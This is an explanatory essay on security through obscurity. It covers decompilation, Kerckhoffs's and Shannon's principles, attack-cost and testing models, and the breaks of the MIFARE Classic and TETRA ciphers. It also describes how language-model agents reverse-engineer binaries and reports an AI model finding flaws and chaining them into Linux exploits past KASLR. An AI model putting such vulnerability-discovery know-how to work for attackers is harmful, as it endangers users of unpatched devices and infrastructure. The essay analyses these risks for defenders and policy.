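# Security through obscurity and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws

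## What secrecy of code and design means

Security through obscurity means relying on the secrecy of a system's code or design to keep attackers out. Makers of routers, car parts and office software seldom publish how their products work, so an attacker has to work that out first, which has traditionally taken scarce skill and a lot of time. Language models, which generate text and computer code in response to written requests, can now do part of this work. It is unclear how much protection secrecy still provides, and therefore whether criminals and small groups can now do things that used to take the resources of a state.

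People distrusted security through obscurity long before computers existed. The modern terms are easiest to learn from a single example, such as an imaginary electronic controller beside an office door that reads staff cards and unlocks the door if the card is authorized.

### From source code to binary

The maker's programmers write source code, which is the program in the form that people read and edit. One small piece of it might look like this:

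```c
/* Refuse cards that are past their expiry date. */
bool card_is_valid(const Card *card, Date today) {
    return card->expiry >= today;
}
```

The chip in the controller cannot run that text. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions that the chip carries out. The maker ships the result, called the binary. Software built into a device such as a router, a phone or this controller is also called firmware.

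According to *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), compilation discards variable names, function names, comments and much of the information about types, the labels that mark one value as a date and another as a card number. Compilation also turns loops and conditions into jumps from one instruction to another. To use an expiry date, the chip needs only the number's position in memory, not a label identifying it as a date.

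The behaviour has to stay. A controller that must refuse expired cards needs the comparison somewhere in its binary, and whoever holds the binary holds the comparison too. Reverse engineering is the work of getting it back out: finding how a product functions from the product itself, without its design documents or source code. The usual instrument is a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code into approximate, readable source code. From the fragment above it might produce this:

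```c
int FUN_0001a4c0(int param_1, int param_2) {
    return param_2 <= *(int *)(param_1 + 12);
}
```

Both versions do the same thing, but a reader of the second has to work out what the code is for. No tool can restore the original with certainty, because many different source programs can compile to the same binary, as *Decaf* (2026), a paper on decompiling with neural networks, points out. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models that recover source code, describes how ordinary tools work. They translate the machine code into an intermediate form, trace how data and control move through it, and then use rules of thumb to guess its structure and types. The output preserves the low-level behaviour well but is hard to read, and heavily optimised or deliberately scrambled code can make the tools fail altogether.

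These tools are widely available. The Hex-Rays decompiler has been sold commercially since 2007. Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) built for its own analysts, became free to all in 2019. The NSA's one-page description, *GHIDRA*, mentions decompilation along with hundreds of other features.

### Flaws, demonstrations and attacks

Suppose the controller mishandles one kind of malformed message from the building's network. That is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. In their influential tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) describe such flaws as paths around the intended limits on access. Normal use will not expose these paths, they write, because normal users do not attempt unauthorized access. The controller can therefore open the right doors for years despite the flaw. Because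 the flaw is part of the program's behaviour, the compiler copies it into every binary.

A researcher who sends the malformed message to a controller on a workbench and sees it crash has a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw is real and that someone can trigger it. The crash is a nuisance, but it does not open the door. That takes an exploit, a working program that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Turning a crash into a dependable exploit can be most of the work.

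A flaw is a zero-day while the maker doesn't know about it. It becomes an N-day once someone discloses it publicly, and remains one as long as some systems lack the fix. If the maker publishes corrected firmware in March and a caretaker installs it in September, the six months in between are the patch gap, during which an attacker can study a flaw that is already public.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and Shannon's maxim

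The classic argument against secret designs comes from military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves indefinitely. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing problems. This requirement led to Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure when outsiders know everything about it except the key.

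Kerckhoffs used "secret" to mean the material part of a system, its tables, codebooks and machines. He argued that even if no clerk is a traitor, a codebook in too many hands is at risk in every engagement that one of its holders takes part in. He condemned the French army's code dictionary of the time on that ground alone, and wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy if they liked.

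Some authorities of the day thought a cipher that held for three or four hours was good enough, because orders in the field go stale quickly. In today's terms, they accepted friction, which makes an attack tedious, while Kerckhoffs wanted a hard barrier, which blocks an attack however much ordinary effort the attacker spends. Kerckhoffs answered that some messages stay sensitive for more than a day, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. An enemy who has broken one message can also immediately read every later one sent under the same key.

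The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the idea its mathematical form. Diffie (2015), in *Preface to Claude Shannon’s A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, traces the work to a classified report of 1945, whose content on ciphers came out in the open literature four years later. There Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, defines a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key. Key number *i* turns the message *M* into the cryptogram *E*, and the recipient runs the same transformation backwards:

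*E* = *T*ᵢ*M*,  *M* = *T*ᵢ⁻¹*E*

Shannon's maxim, "the enemy knows the system", is the assumption that the enemy knows the whole family of transformations and how likely each key is, but not the value of *i*, the key in use.

Shannon foresaw the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system, and he had two replies. The first is that assuming they know it is pessimistic and therefore safe, and is realistic in the long run because designers must expect the enemy to find their system out. The second is that if a codebreaker cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message, the choice of type can count as part of the key. A secret design then adds only a little secrecy. A choice among three designs multiplies the possibilities by three, whereas a cipher that merely swaps each letter of the alphabet for another already has 26! keys, a 27-digit number. In the extreme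 case, a system with a single fixed transformation and no choice of key has no secrecy in Shannon's sense, because the codebreaker and the recipient hold the same information.

A cipher can have a huge number of keys and still be weak. Anyone can break a cipher that swaps each letter for another by counting which letters occur most often, as Kerckhoffs showed with pencil and paper. Shannon calculated that a few dozen intercepted letters of an English message usually leave only one possible reading. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a design should be secure even when it is known, so publishing a weak design does not satisfy it.

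### Why a key is not like a design

Suppose each building that uses the door controller has its own key, a long random number shared between the controller and the staff cards. If one key leaks, the building's manager can replace it the same afternoon, and other buildings are unaffected. The design, however, is the same in every unit the maker has sold. If the locks hold only because nobody knows the design, one leak exposes every unit, and the maker would have to invent, test and distribute a new product. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, concludes more generally that any secret is a possible point of breakage, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace.

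That last condition, the ability to change keys at will, is part of Kerckhoffs's third requirement, but people who cite the principle often forget it, as Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. Kerckhoffs himself warned that an army should not count on managing the change in the confusion of a long campaign. A maker who programs the same factory password into every controller ignores the condition. The password is hard to replace and anyone can find it in the binary, so for practical purposes it is part of the design rather than a key.

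One can also calculate the strength of a key. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. That may well be enough if an attacker has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. There is no such calculation for a concealed design, because the attacker searches for a mistake in it instead of running through a list of possible designs. Saltzer and Schroeder concede that it is very hard to estimate reliably how long such a search will take. A maker who relies on obscurity therefore depends on a search time that nobody has measured, and would have trouble noticing if it fell.

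Saltzer and Schroeder include a version of Kerckhoffs's rule, which they credit to earlier work, among their design principles for computers, under the name "open design". An open design lets many reviewers look for errors without the review itself endangering the system, and lets a sceptical customer check the system before relying on it. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. In a footnote, they note that some people, especially those used to military security, disagree. These people accept that a mechanism must not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but still prefer to keep the design private because secrecy makes an attack harder and, in particular, increases the attacker's risk of detection. This preference is compatible with Kerckhoffs's rule, which requires engineers to assume that attackers know the design but does not require anyone to publish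 it.

### Four kinds of secret

Arguments about obscurity often go wrong because "secret" can refer to a key, a design, source code or knowledge of an unfixed flaw, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

Design and source code are the easiest pair to confuse. The controller's design consists of decisions about how it works, such as which messages it accepts and how it checks that a card is genuine. The maker could print all of that in a manual and still keep the source code private. The source code is one implementation of the design and has mistakes of its own, so the malformed message from the building's network might crash a controller whose design is sound. When the source code of a product already on sale leaks, outsiders gain the names and comments that the compiler removed. These can save them a lot of work, though they could already study the shipped program's behaviour.

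Knowledge of an unfixed flaw is a different matter. Nobody chose the flaw, the maker may be the last to learn of it, and keeping quiet about it doesn't stop someone else from finding it independently. The knowledge loses its value only on systems whose owners install a fix. An engineer can hold firmly to Kerckhoffs's principle and still ask a researcher to keep quiet for some weeks while a fix is prepared, because the flaw was never meant to be part of the defence. Whether a few weeks of silence are still as useful as they used to be is a separate question that has to be settled by evidence.

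### Shipped products and services

Anyone who buys the door controller, or downloads an update for it, may be able to obtain its binary. The maker can make this harder, for example by encrypting updates or locking the chip against readout, but the device must hold the program in a form it can execute, and the maker does not control who has physical access to the device. For products like this, secrecy mostly withholds the names and comments in the source code, so the program takes more effort to understand.

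Now suppose the maker also runs a website where managers add and remove staff cards. Its code never leaves the maker's servers. An outsider can learn something about its behaviour by sending requests and studying the responses, but has no binary to decompile. Kerckhoffs's worry about secrets in too many hands is weaker here because there are few copies and the owner controls them all, though it still applies, since employees leave and intruders steal files. Many products combine code that is shipped with code that stays on a server. The phone app that opens the door, for example, is a shipped binary that sends requests to the maker's server. Anyone who takes the app apart learns which requests the server expects, but not what the server does with them.

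### Language-model agents

A language model only produces text. An agent combines a language model with an ordinary program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it as new text, repeating this until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Given the controller's firmware, an agent can call up the decompiler's version of a routine, propose meaningful names for its parts, and run the code to check whether those names fit. Much of the work still depends on older tools. Of the eighteen language-model methods for recovering source code that Kohli and colleagues reviewed, twelve start from a decompiler's output, several feed back the results of compiling or running the recovered code, and only one is a free-standing agent that chooses its own tools. Shimane and colleagues found a similar division across some 400 studies, with conventional analysis still dominating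 the recovery of a program's structure and machine learning used mostly for names, readability and direct translation into source code. The models mostly supply what compilation removed, and they do so by informed guessing. Kohli and colleagues warn that a model can write code that looks flawless but subtly changes what the original program did, which is why it is important to run the result. Some agents use a model that its developer hosts and can monitor for abuse. Others use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

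## The argument that cheaper analysis removes the protection

If a language-model agent can restore much of what compilation removed, keeping source code private may now give makers little protection. In September 2026 the technology news site *The Register* published an article declaring security through obscurity dead because of AI. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ окончательно разрушает «безопасность через неясность»* ("AI is destroying security through obscurity for good"), relayed the argument for the Russian site SecurityLab. Antipov agrees with older critics that secrecy was never a proper defence, but describes it as a practical obstacle, since unfamiliar firmware and undocumented protocols could keep a product out of reach of mass attacks for years. On this view, agents now get through such material so quickly that the obstacle hardly matters. *how ai is actually remaking security*, from the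 industry newsletter Venture in Security, also calls the end of security by obscurity the biggest change under way in the industry.

Some of Antipov's evidence has little to do with secrecy. Microsoft fixed a record 966 flaws in its September updates, for example, but its own engineers have the source code, and the total does not show how many of those flaws anyone found without it. The thesis is easier to judge as an explicit argument:

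1. Secrecy protects a system mainly by raising the cost of understanding it.
2. Language models sharply reduce that cost.
3. Closed systems have had less scrutiny from outsiders, so they still contain more flaws that are easy to find.
4. Therefore closed systems lose the most protection as models improve.

The fall in the cost of analysis is enough to show that closed systems lose some protection. The conclusion that they lose the most depends on the claim about scrutiny, which is the hardest to establish.

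### What an attack costs

An attacker who wants money will go ahead only if the attack pays. In its simplest form, the condition is

*p* × *G* > *C*ᵤ + *C*ₓ

where *p* is the probability of success, *G* is the gain, *C*ᵤ is the cost of understanding the system, and *C*ₓ is the cost of finding a flaw in it and using it.

Here is an example with invented figures. A criminal would gain $100,000 by getting past a building's door controller and has an even chance of success, so the expected gain is $50,000. Specialists would charge $90,000 to work out how the firmware works and $30,000 to find a flaw and build an exploit. The attack costs $120,000 and loses $70,000 on average, so nobody attempts it for money, even if the firmware is badly written. Now suppose that an AI model cuts the first cost to $3,000 and the second to $5,000. The same attack costs $8,000 and makes an average profit of $42,000,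 although the controller has no new flaws and its source code has not leaked.

In this example, the fall in *C*ᵤ alone would make the attack pay, because it would bring the total down to $33,000. The fall in *C*ₓ alone would leave the total at $95,000, which is too high. If the specialists had instead charged $30,000 for understanding and $90,000 for the rest, only the fall in *C*ₓ would have been enough on its own. How much secrecy protects a product therefore depends on how the attacker's costs divide between understanding and the rest, and a maker whose firmware is easy to read but hard to exploit never got much protection from it.

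A lower cost also lets an attacker fail more often. At $120,000, even certain success would not justify the attempt, whereas at $8,000 an 8% chance of success is enough to break even. In *Vulnerability Finding*, an early 2026 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the security author Adam Shostack writes that attackers can now budget a sum per zero-day. He adds that they can tolerate false alarms that would overwhelm a software maker's developers, because attackers have to build a working exploit anyway, which weeds out the mistakes. Cheap tools also bring in people who could not have done the work themselves. Bruce Schneier describes this gap in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026).

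The number of installations also matters, because an attacker has to understand a product only once and can then use the knowledge wherever the product is installed. If three buildings used the controller and each offered an expected $50,000, the attack would have paid even at the old price. Secrecy can never have given much protection to a product with thousands of lucrative users. On this reasoning, the products that newly become worth attacking are those with few installations or small prizes, which previously didn't justify a specialist's time.

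The inequality leaves out the risk of getting caught. Anyone who buys a controller can take it apart at home without the maker noticing, but every experiment on the maker's website reaches a machine that the maker can watch. Shostack doubts that keeping source code closed matters much for shipped programs, since models can analyze binaries well. He accepts, however, that owners who have set up detection and response can notice probes of code that runs only on their own systems. The premise that secrecy works by raising costs therefore fits shipped products better than services, whose owners can withhold the program altogether.

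### Keys, friction and hard barriers

The same fall in price would hardly weaken a good key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a trillion guesses a second, an attacker would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average to find the key. If guesses became a thousand times cheaper, the same money would cut the average to 5 × 10¹⁵ years, still hundreds of thousands of times the age of the universe. Because 1,000 is close to 2¹⁰, this removes only about 10 of the 128 bits of protection, which a designer can restore by lengthening the key. In the invented example, a thirtyfold fall in the cost of understanding was enough to reverse the criminal's decision, and the maker had no comparable way to restore the lost protection.

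A strong key does not protect against flaws in the program that handles it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's tests of a model that it initially released only to selected partners. The model found weaknesses in widely used cryptography libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt private communications. All of these weaknesses came from oversights in the code, not from having too few possible keys.

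In the same April 2026 post, Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that work mainly through friction from those that impose hard barriers. Models run at large scale can get through tedious steps quickly, so they expect friction to become considerably weaker and hard barriers to remain valuable. In the cost model, friction such as missing names and undocumented protocols adds to the costs on the right of the inequality, which models can reduce. A hard barrier lowers the probability of success on the left, and if that probability is close to zero, a cheap attack is no more worthwhile than an expensive one.

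The post's two examples of hard barriers protect a computer's memory. KASLR (kernel address space layout randomization) places the core of the operating system at a random location, so an attacker who can alter memory does not know where to aim. W^X lets a region of memory be writable or executable but not both, which stops an attacker from writing new instructions and then running them.

KASLR is an awkward example, because the post also describes the model getting past it by using one flaw to learn where things were in memory and another to change them. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two, three or four flaws into a working exploit for Linux, whose source code is public. KASLR forced the attacker to find an additional flaw, but that gives good protection only while such flaws are hard to find, and AI-assisted searching makes them easier to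 find. Some barriers that do more than add friction but do not make an attack impossible may therefore weaken too.

Other results in the post support the distinction. The model also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. The post attributes this to Linux's layered defences, which did not depend on hiding the design, since anyone can read the Linux source code.

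Security engineers were uneasy about friction well before these models existed. In 2020 a former member of Project Zero, Google's flaw-finding team, complained on the blog addxorrol that people often justified new protections with vague claims that they "raise the bar". Such claims made it hard for outsiders to judge the design, and the protections could heavily burden the people running the systems.

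### Understanding a program and exploiting it

The least disputed part of the argument is that models make unfamiliar code cheaper to read. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a paper on how models change the economics of software flaws, lists several tasks that become cheaper: reading code, forming hypotheses, producing small test cases, drafting reports and exploring many targets in parallel. The paper cautions that this does not mean a dependable exploit now costs only as much as running the model. A suspicion about a piece of code is a candidate report. It becomes an accepted vulnerability when the maintainers confirm that it is a real security problem, and an exploitable one only if there is also a credible way to attack through it. Cheaper reading can produce many candidates that are worthless to an attacker.

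This is a good reason not to estimate the cost of an attack by multiplying the number of reported flaws by the price of a model run, but it is a weaker argument for obscurity. Even if the exploit in the invented example still cost $30,000, the attack would become profitable once understanding became cheap. Exploits are also getting cheaper in some cases. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of two exploits for already public Linux flaws at under $1,000 and under $2,000.

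An attacker also does not need a perfect reconstruction of the source code. Kohli and colleagues warn that a model can subtly change what a program does, which would be a serious problem for an engineer who planned to maintain the reconstructed version. Someone looking for a flaw can use the reconstruction to find possible flaws, then check whether they exist in the original binary. In Anthropic's work on closed products, the researchers gave the model both the reconstructed code and the binary, and told it to validate its findings against the binary. Mistakes in the reconstruction waste some of the search, but the attacker can still find real flaws.

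### Anderson's equivalence result

The premise about scrutiny is disputed. In 2002 Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that under ideal conditions, opening a system helps attackers find flaws exactly as much as it helps defenders find and remove them, so it makes no difference to security whether the system is open or closed. A later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, covers the argument more fully.

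Anderson starts from the theory of how software becomes more reliable through testing. Let *ε* be the chance that one random test hits a particular flaw. The flaw then escapes *t* tests with probability *e*^(−*εt*), so testers tend to remove the common flaws first and leave the rare ones. In a large program, the number of flaws with a rate near *ε* is roughly *k*/*ε*, where *k* reflects how bad the code was to begin with. There are a few common flaws, in other words, and a great many rare ones. Adding up the chances that the next test hits each remaining flaw gives

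∫ *ε* · (*k*/*ε*) · *e*^(−*εt*) d*ε* = *k*/*t*

With *k* set to 1, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing and repair will fail about once in the next 10,000 hours. An attacker's search counts as testing, so *k*/*t* is also the attacker's chance of success per hour.

Now close the system, and suppose that every flaw becomes *λ* times harder to find, for testers and attackers alike. Each *ε* turns into *ε*/*λ*, both in the chance of a hit and in the chance that the flaw has survived:

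∫ (*ε*/*λ*) · (*k*/*ε*) · *e*^(−*εt*/*λ*) d*ε* = *k*/*t*

The *λ* cancels because the testers have removed fewer flaws and attackers have correspondingly more trouble finding those that remain. Anderson cites an estimate that *λ* lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems, though the result does not depend on its value.

The cancellation holds only if flaws are equally hard for both sides to find. If they are *a* times harder to find for attackers and *d* times harder for defenders, the same calculation gives *kd*/*at*. Secrecy can therefore help a maker whose own staff test with the source code while attackers have only the binary. Such a maker might have *d* = 1 and *a* = 5, which would make it five times safer than under equal conditions. Anderson doubted that the advantage would last for big commercial products, because tens of thousands of outside testers without source code soon do far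 more testing than a few dozen insiders with it.

Language models can shift the balance in the attacker's favor. Suppose a closed product has had 10,000 hours of testing, with flaws five times harder for everyone to find than they would be in an open one. An attacker can expect to search for 10,000 hours before finding a flaw. If new tools then remove the extra difficulty, that figure drops to 2,000 hours, even if the owner gets the same tools on the same day, because all the earlier testing was done without them. To restore the old level of safety, the owner has to test for another 8,000 hours with the new tools and fix the flaws found. Anderson warned that his result holds only at equilibrium and that such transitional effects could dominate in practice. Carlini and colleagues similarly predict that AI may favor attackers in the short term and defenders in the long run.

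### When only one side searches

Anderson assumed that there are enough flaws for statistics to apply, that they are independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. The last assumption fails completely when only attackers are looking. In the formula, *t* counts the testing that leads to repairs. Criminals keep the flaws they find secret, so their searching adds nothing to *t*, however long they search. If the maker of the door controller has gone out of business, *t* stopped growing when the last programmer left, while better tools continue to reduce *a*.

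Even a vendor that receives reports may be slow to act on them. Anderson mentions a study of IBM mainframes in which the company fixed bugs the eighth time someone reported them. His own team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing internally about which department was to blame.

Discoveries of flaws are not independent when one leads to others. Banks used specialised processors to protect the PINs of cash machine cards for some twenty years. The design was fairly obscure, and although some manuals were available online, few people outside the payment industry took an interest. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The earlier absence of known attacks on these processors had mostly reflected a lack of attention.

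When each flaw is hard to find, attackers also have an advantage because they need only one. In Anderson's extreme case, a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours on average to find. An attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about a thousand, and has only a 0.1% chance of having removed the one that the attacker uses. Cheaper searching does not easily solve this. If the defender searched for a billion hours, the chance would rise to 63%, but some 370,000 flaws would remain and the attacker would still need only about 2,700 hours to find one. Defenders do better when their tools help them remove whole classes of flaw, or when programs have fewer flaws to begin with.

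Anderson's formula does not include the incentives that determine who searches for flaws. Park and Park (2026) study these incentives with game theory in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. In their model, malicious hackers and good-faith researchers each decide which system to examine, if any, and examining a closed system costs more. Among those who examine the same system, each person's chance of finding a flaw first depends on their share of the total skill. Malicious hackers can usually expect to earn more from a flaw than researchers can from reporting it, so they are more willing to pay the higher cost. Park and Park prove that, when there are enough hackers, a malicious hacker is more likely to find the flaw first in a closed system than in an open one.

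This result supports the suspicion about closed systems, but it is a theorem about a simplified model of hackers. Park and Park know of no rigorous empirical study of the question, and say one would be difficult because nobody can observe how a closed system would have fared if it had been open. Their proof also assumes that at least some good-faith researchers can examine open systems at no cost. If there is even a small cost for everyone, the result does not automatically hold, although they expect it to hold in practice.

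Cheaper analysis has a mixed effect in such a model. In the invented example, neither a criminal nor an honest researcher would have spent $120,000 to analyze the door controller. At $8,000, the criminal makes a profit, while a researcher who hopes for a $5,000 reward still loses money. If the cost falls much further, researchers can afford to look too, and closed systems may get some of the scrutiny they missed. But the risk of a lawsuit also keeps researchers away, and a language model does not reduce that risk. Park and Park count a promise not to sue good-faith researchers as part of what makes a system open.

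Open code does not always get as much scrutiny as its defenders assume. Carlini and colleagues' model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, an open-source video library that researchers had tested very heavily. Anderson had already observed that assurance depends on the scrutiny a component actually receives, not on what it might receive. Neglected programs probably keep more of their easily found flaws, and closed programs are probably more likely to be neglected. But a popular closed product with a large security team may be in better shape than an open library with one overworked volunteer.

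### First attacks and repeated attacks

Anderson treats each attack as one more test in a long series, but secrecy looks better when an attack is not part of such a series. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor then at Ohio State University, compares two conflicting slogans. Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity," while the American military taught that "loose lips sink ships." Swire concludes that both are often wrong and sets out to explain when secrecy helps.

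How well secrecy protects depends heavily on whether the attack is the first or a repeat. A hidden alarm in the corridor behind the office door may well catch the first burglar, who has no reason to expect it. If that burglar gets away and talks, the alarm is much less likely to catch the tenth. Secrecy is therefore most useful when attackers get few attempts, learn little from each one, and do not share what they learn, and when the defender can change the arrangement before the next attempt. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) explains that Swire calls the amount an attacker learns from each attack *L*, and that he ranks his variables as high or low without putting numbers on them. Surveillance is one of his cases in which secrecy helps a great deal, because people who do not know that someone is listening have little opportunity to learn how to avoid it.

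Software sold to the public usually meets none of these conditions. An attacker can test a purchased controller thousands of times, learn from every crash, and share the results, while the maker may need months to change the product. Agents weaken secrecy further because they make attempts cheaper and can use the result of one attempt to choose the next. Secrecy is more effective for software on a server, because the owner can limit the number of attempts, notice a suspicious run of failures, and change the program the same day. An owner who keeps no logs and rarely updates the server loses most of that advantage.

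Swire points out in a follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, that competition as well as security affects what companies keep secret. A company may hide its source code from competitors, or open it because a common standard would attract more customers. Companies may therefore keep their code closed even if they accept that secrecy no longer deters attackers.

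### Schneier's conditional forecast

There may be no single answer to whether cheaper analysis favours attackers or defenders overall. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Lohn found that AI would strengthen some of these arguments, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged.

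In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on 7 April 2026, Schneier expected attackers to concentrate first on open-source programs, including open-source parts inside commercial products, because flaws are easier to find in source code. The first of five unknowns he listed was how well AI tools would work on closed commercial software. He believed these tools would soon be able to find flaws from a copy of the shipped product alone. If so, he wrote, commercial software would be vulnerable as well.

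The same day, Carlini and colleagues reported that their model had found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems by analysing the binaries. They could not yet publish the details because the makers had not fixed the flaws, and they did not say how often such attempts had failed. The report shows that this can be done, but not how much harder it is than searching source code, and the remaining value of secrecy depends on that difference.

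Schneier was fairly optimistic about new software, because a defender who finds and repairs a flaw permanently denies it to every attacker. He also described "instant software", which an AI writes for one person or organisation and which may exist only briefly. Secrecy might still protect such programs, since outsiders would usually have no copy to analyse unless someone uploaded one to a shared library.

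He was most concerned about the software in connected devices such as cars, refrigerators and security cameras, and in power grids, refineries and chemical plants. He thinks consumer device software is generally poor and much industrial software is old. Many of these products have no team responsible for updates, and some cannot be updated at all. Owners of such products cannot put in the extra hours of searching and repair that Anderson's formula requires, whatever tools are available.

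## How secret designs were broken before language models

Outsiders recovered secret designs long before language models could help them, and their record is the baseline for judging how much difference the models make. In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008), Nohl, Evans and colleagues list secret ciphers that had already been broken, including two that protected GSM mobile phone calls and others used in car remote controls. The best documented cases are an access card and a police radio system.

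### MIFARE Classic

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card used to open office doors and pay fares on public transport. Philips introduced it in 1994, and its spin-off NXP later took over production. In *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008) estimated that about 200 million were in use, or 85% of the market for contactless smart cards. The card and reader use a cipher called CRYPTO1 to prove to each other that they hold the same key. NXP kept the cipher as a trade secret and built it only into circuitry, so there was no binary to decompile.

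For a while, CRYPTO1's secrecy protected the card even though its keys were far too short. The keys are only 48 bits long, which allows 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, values. Nohl and colleagues found that an array of 64 programmable chips could try them all in under 50 minutes. But testing a key means running the cipher with it, which nobody can do without knowing how the cipher works.

Specialists knew that someone could read the design off the chip, but most assumed it would cost too much. The University of Virginia (2008), where Karsten Nohl was a graduate student, reported that commercial laboratories charged $100,000 to $500,000 for such work, and that the equipment a thief would need cost about $1,000. Nohl and two partners in Germany photographed the chip's layers through an ordinary microscope and wrote software to recognise the repeated circuit elements. They traced the connections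 between them largely by hand, then filled the remaining gaps by watching a card and reader communicate. Affordable general-purpose readers had been on sale only since 2006. In the cost model's terms, the cost of understanding had fallen a hundredfold without any AI, although the $1,000 excludes the researchers' time and training.

Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced the result in Berlin in December 2007 and held back some details. A group at Radboud University in the Netherlands then recovered the cipher without opening a chip, by using a home-made device that cost about €40 to study how genuine readers reacted to faulty login attempts. The group had cloned a working access card by 7 March 2008, according to Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008). As with the banks' PIN processors, earlier discoveries helped. The group had a head start from the Berlin talk, and it guessed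 part of the structure from a related NXP cipher whose description was already online.

The secrecy had also hidden flaws worse than the short key. An attacker could predict the card's random numbers, and weaknesses in the cipher let them find the key without trying every possibility. Garcia and colleagues could recover a key from one or two login attempts with a reader, in less than a second on an ordinary computer. Nohl and colleagues calculated that a 64-bit cipher with better random numbers would have fitted in the same area of silicon, so outside reviewers might have improved the card considerably at no extra hardware cost.

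Even after the Berlin talk, experts overestimated how long the cards would stay safe. In February 2008 the Dutch research organisation TNO advised the government that the country's new transport card would probably be safe for another two years, because an attack needed about $9,000 worth of hardware. Nohl responded in *Cryptanalysis of Crypto-1* with a method that took minutes on a desktop computer. By October the Radboud group had published attacks that worked on both the Dutch card and London's Oyster card. Royal Holloway's *Counter Expertise Review of the TNO Security Analysis of the Dutch OV-chipkaart* criticised TNO for relying too heavily on the current state of the art when estimating future attacks.

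NXP went to court in July 2008 to stop the Radboud paper, but the judge ruled that freedom of expression covered it, as Radboud University (2008) reported. The researchers said that clones of the chip had been available since 2004, according to SecureIDNews' *Dutch researchers publish Mifare hack*. If so, someone knew the design years before the public did. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab found an undisclosed hardware backdoor in a compatible card that a Chinese manufacturer had released in 2020 and designed to resist all known attacks that need only the card.

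### TETRA

TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is the most widely used police radio system outside the United States. Power companies, railways and pipeline operators also use it, sometimes to send commands to equipment. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standardised it in 1995 and published most of the specification, but not the four ciphers. Manufacturers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the ciphers, and had to protect their radios against reverse engineering. The ciphers stayed secret for more than two decades, until *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) published three of them.

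The three men work at Midnight Blue, a small Dutch security consultancy, and had a grant from a non-profit foundation. They began in January 2021 and contacted the Dutch authorities that December. Firmware for several radios was circulating on amateur forums, but the ciphers inside it were encrypted. The researchers chose a common Motorola model, used flaws in its software to take control of it, and deduced the decryption key from tiny variations in the processor's timing. Few people have the skills for this, and the defences were much better than those on the MIFARE chip, where Nohl's team had found no added protection. The researchers avoided radios that seemed to have the cipher built into their circuitry, because those would have taken much more time and money. They needed to break only one model, because radios from different makers have to share the same ciphers.

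One cipher, TEA1, contained a deliberate weakness. Its key is nominally 80 bits long, but one step in the cipher compresses it to 32 bits, which leaves only about 4.3 billion possibilities. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that the researchers could find a key in under a minute on a standard laptop. At that speed, finding a full 80-bit key could take more than 500 million years. Midnight Blue also demonstrated the attack on a consumer laptop from 1998, to answer the claim that 32 bits had been enough when TETRA was new.

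Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, told Zetter that export controls would not have allowed a stronger cipher. Manufacturers knew the cipher had been weakened, but the public did not, because the algorithms were private. ETSI (2023) rejects the word "backdoor" for this weakness. The secrecy hid it from customers who relied on the cipher, including operators of critical infrastructure.

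Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in two of TETRA's secret ciphers, TEA2 and TEA3, which ETSI intended for emergency services. They noticed an odd component in TEA3, but Gregor Leander, a cryptographer at Ruhr University Bochum, examined it for Zetter and saw no way to exploit it. While the ciphers were secret, TETRA's users could not check which ones were sound.

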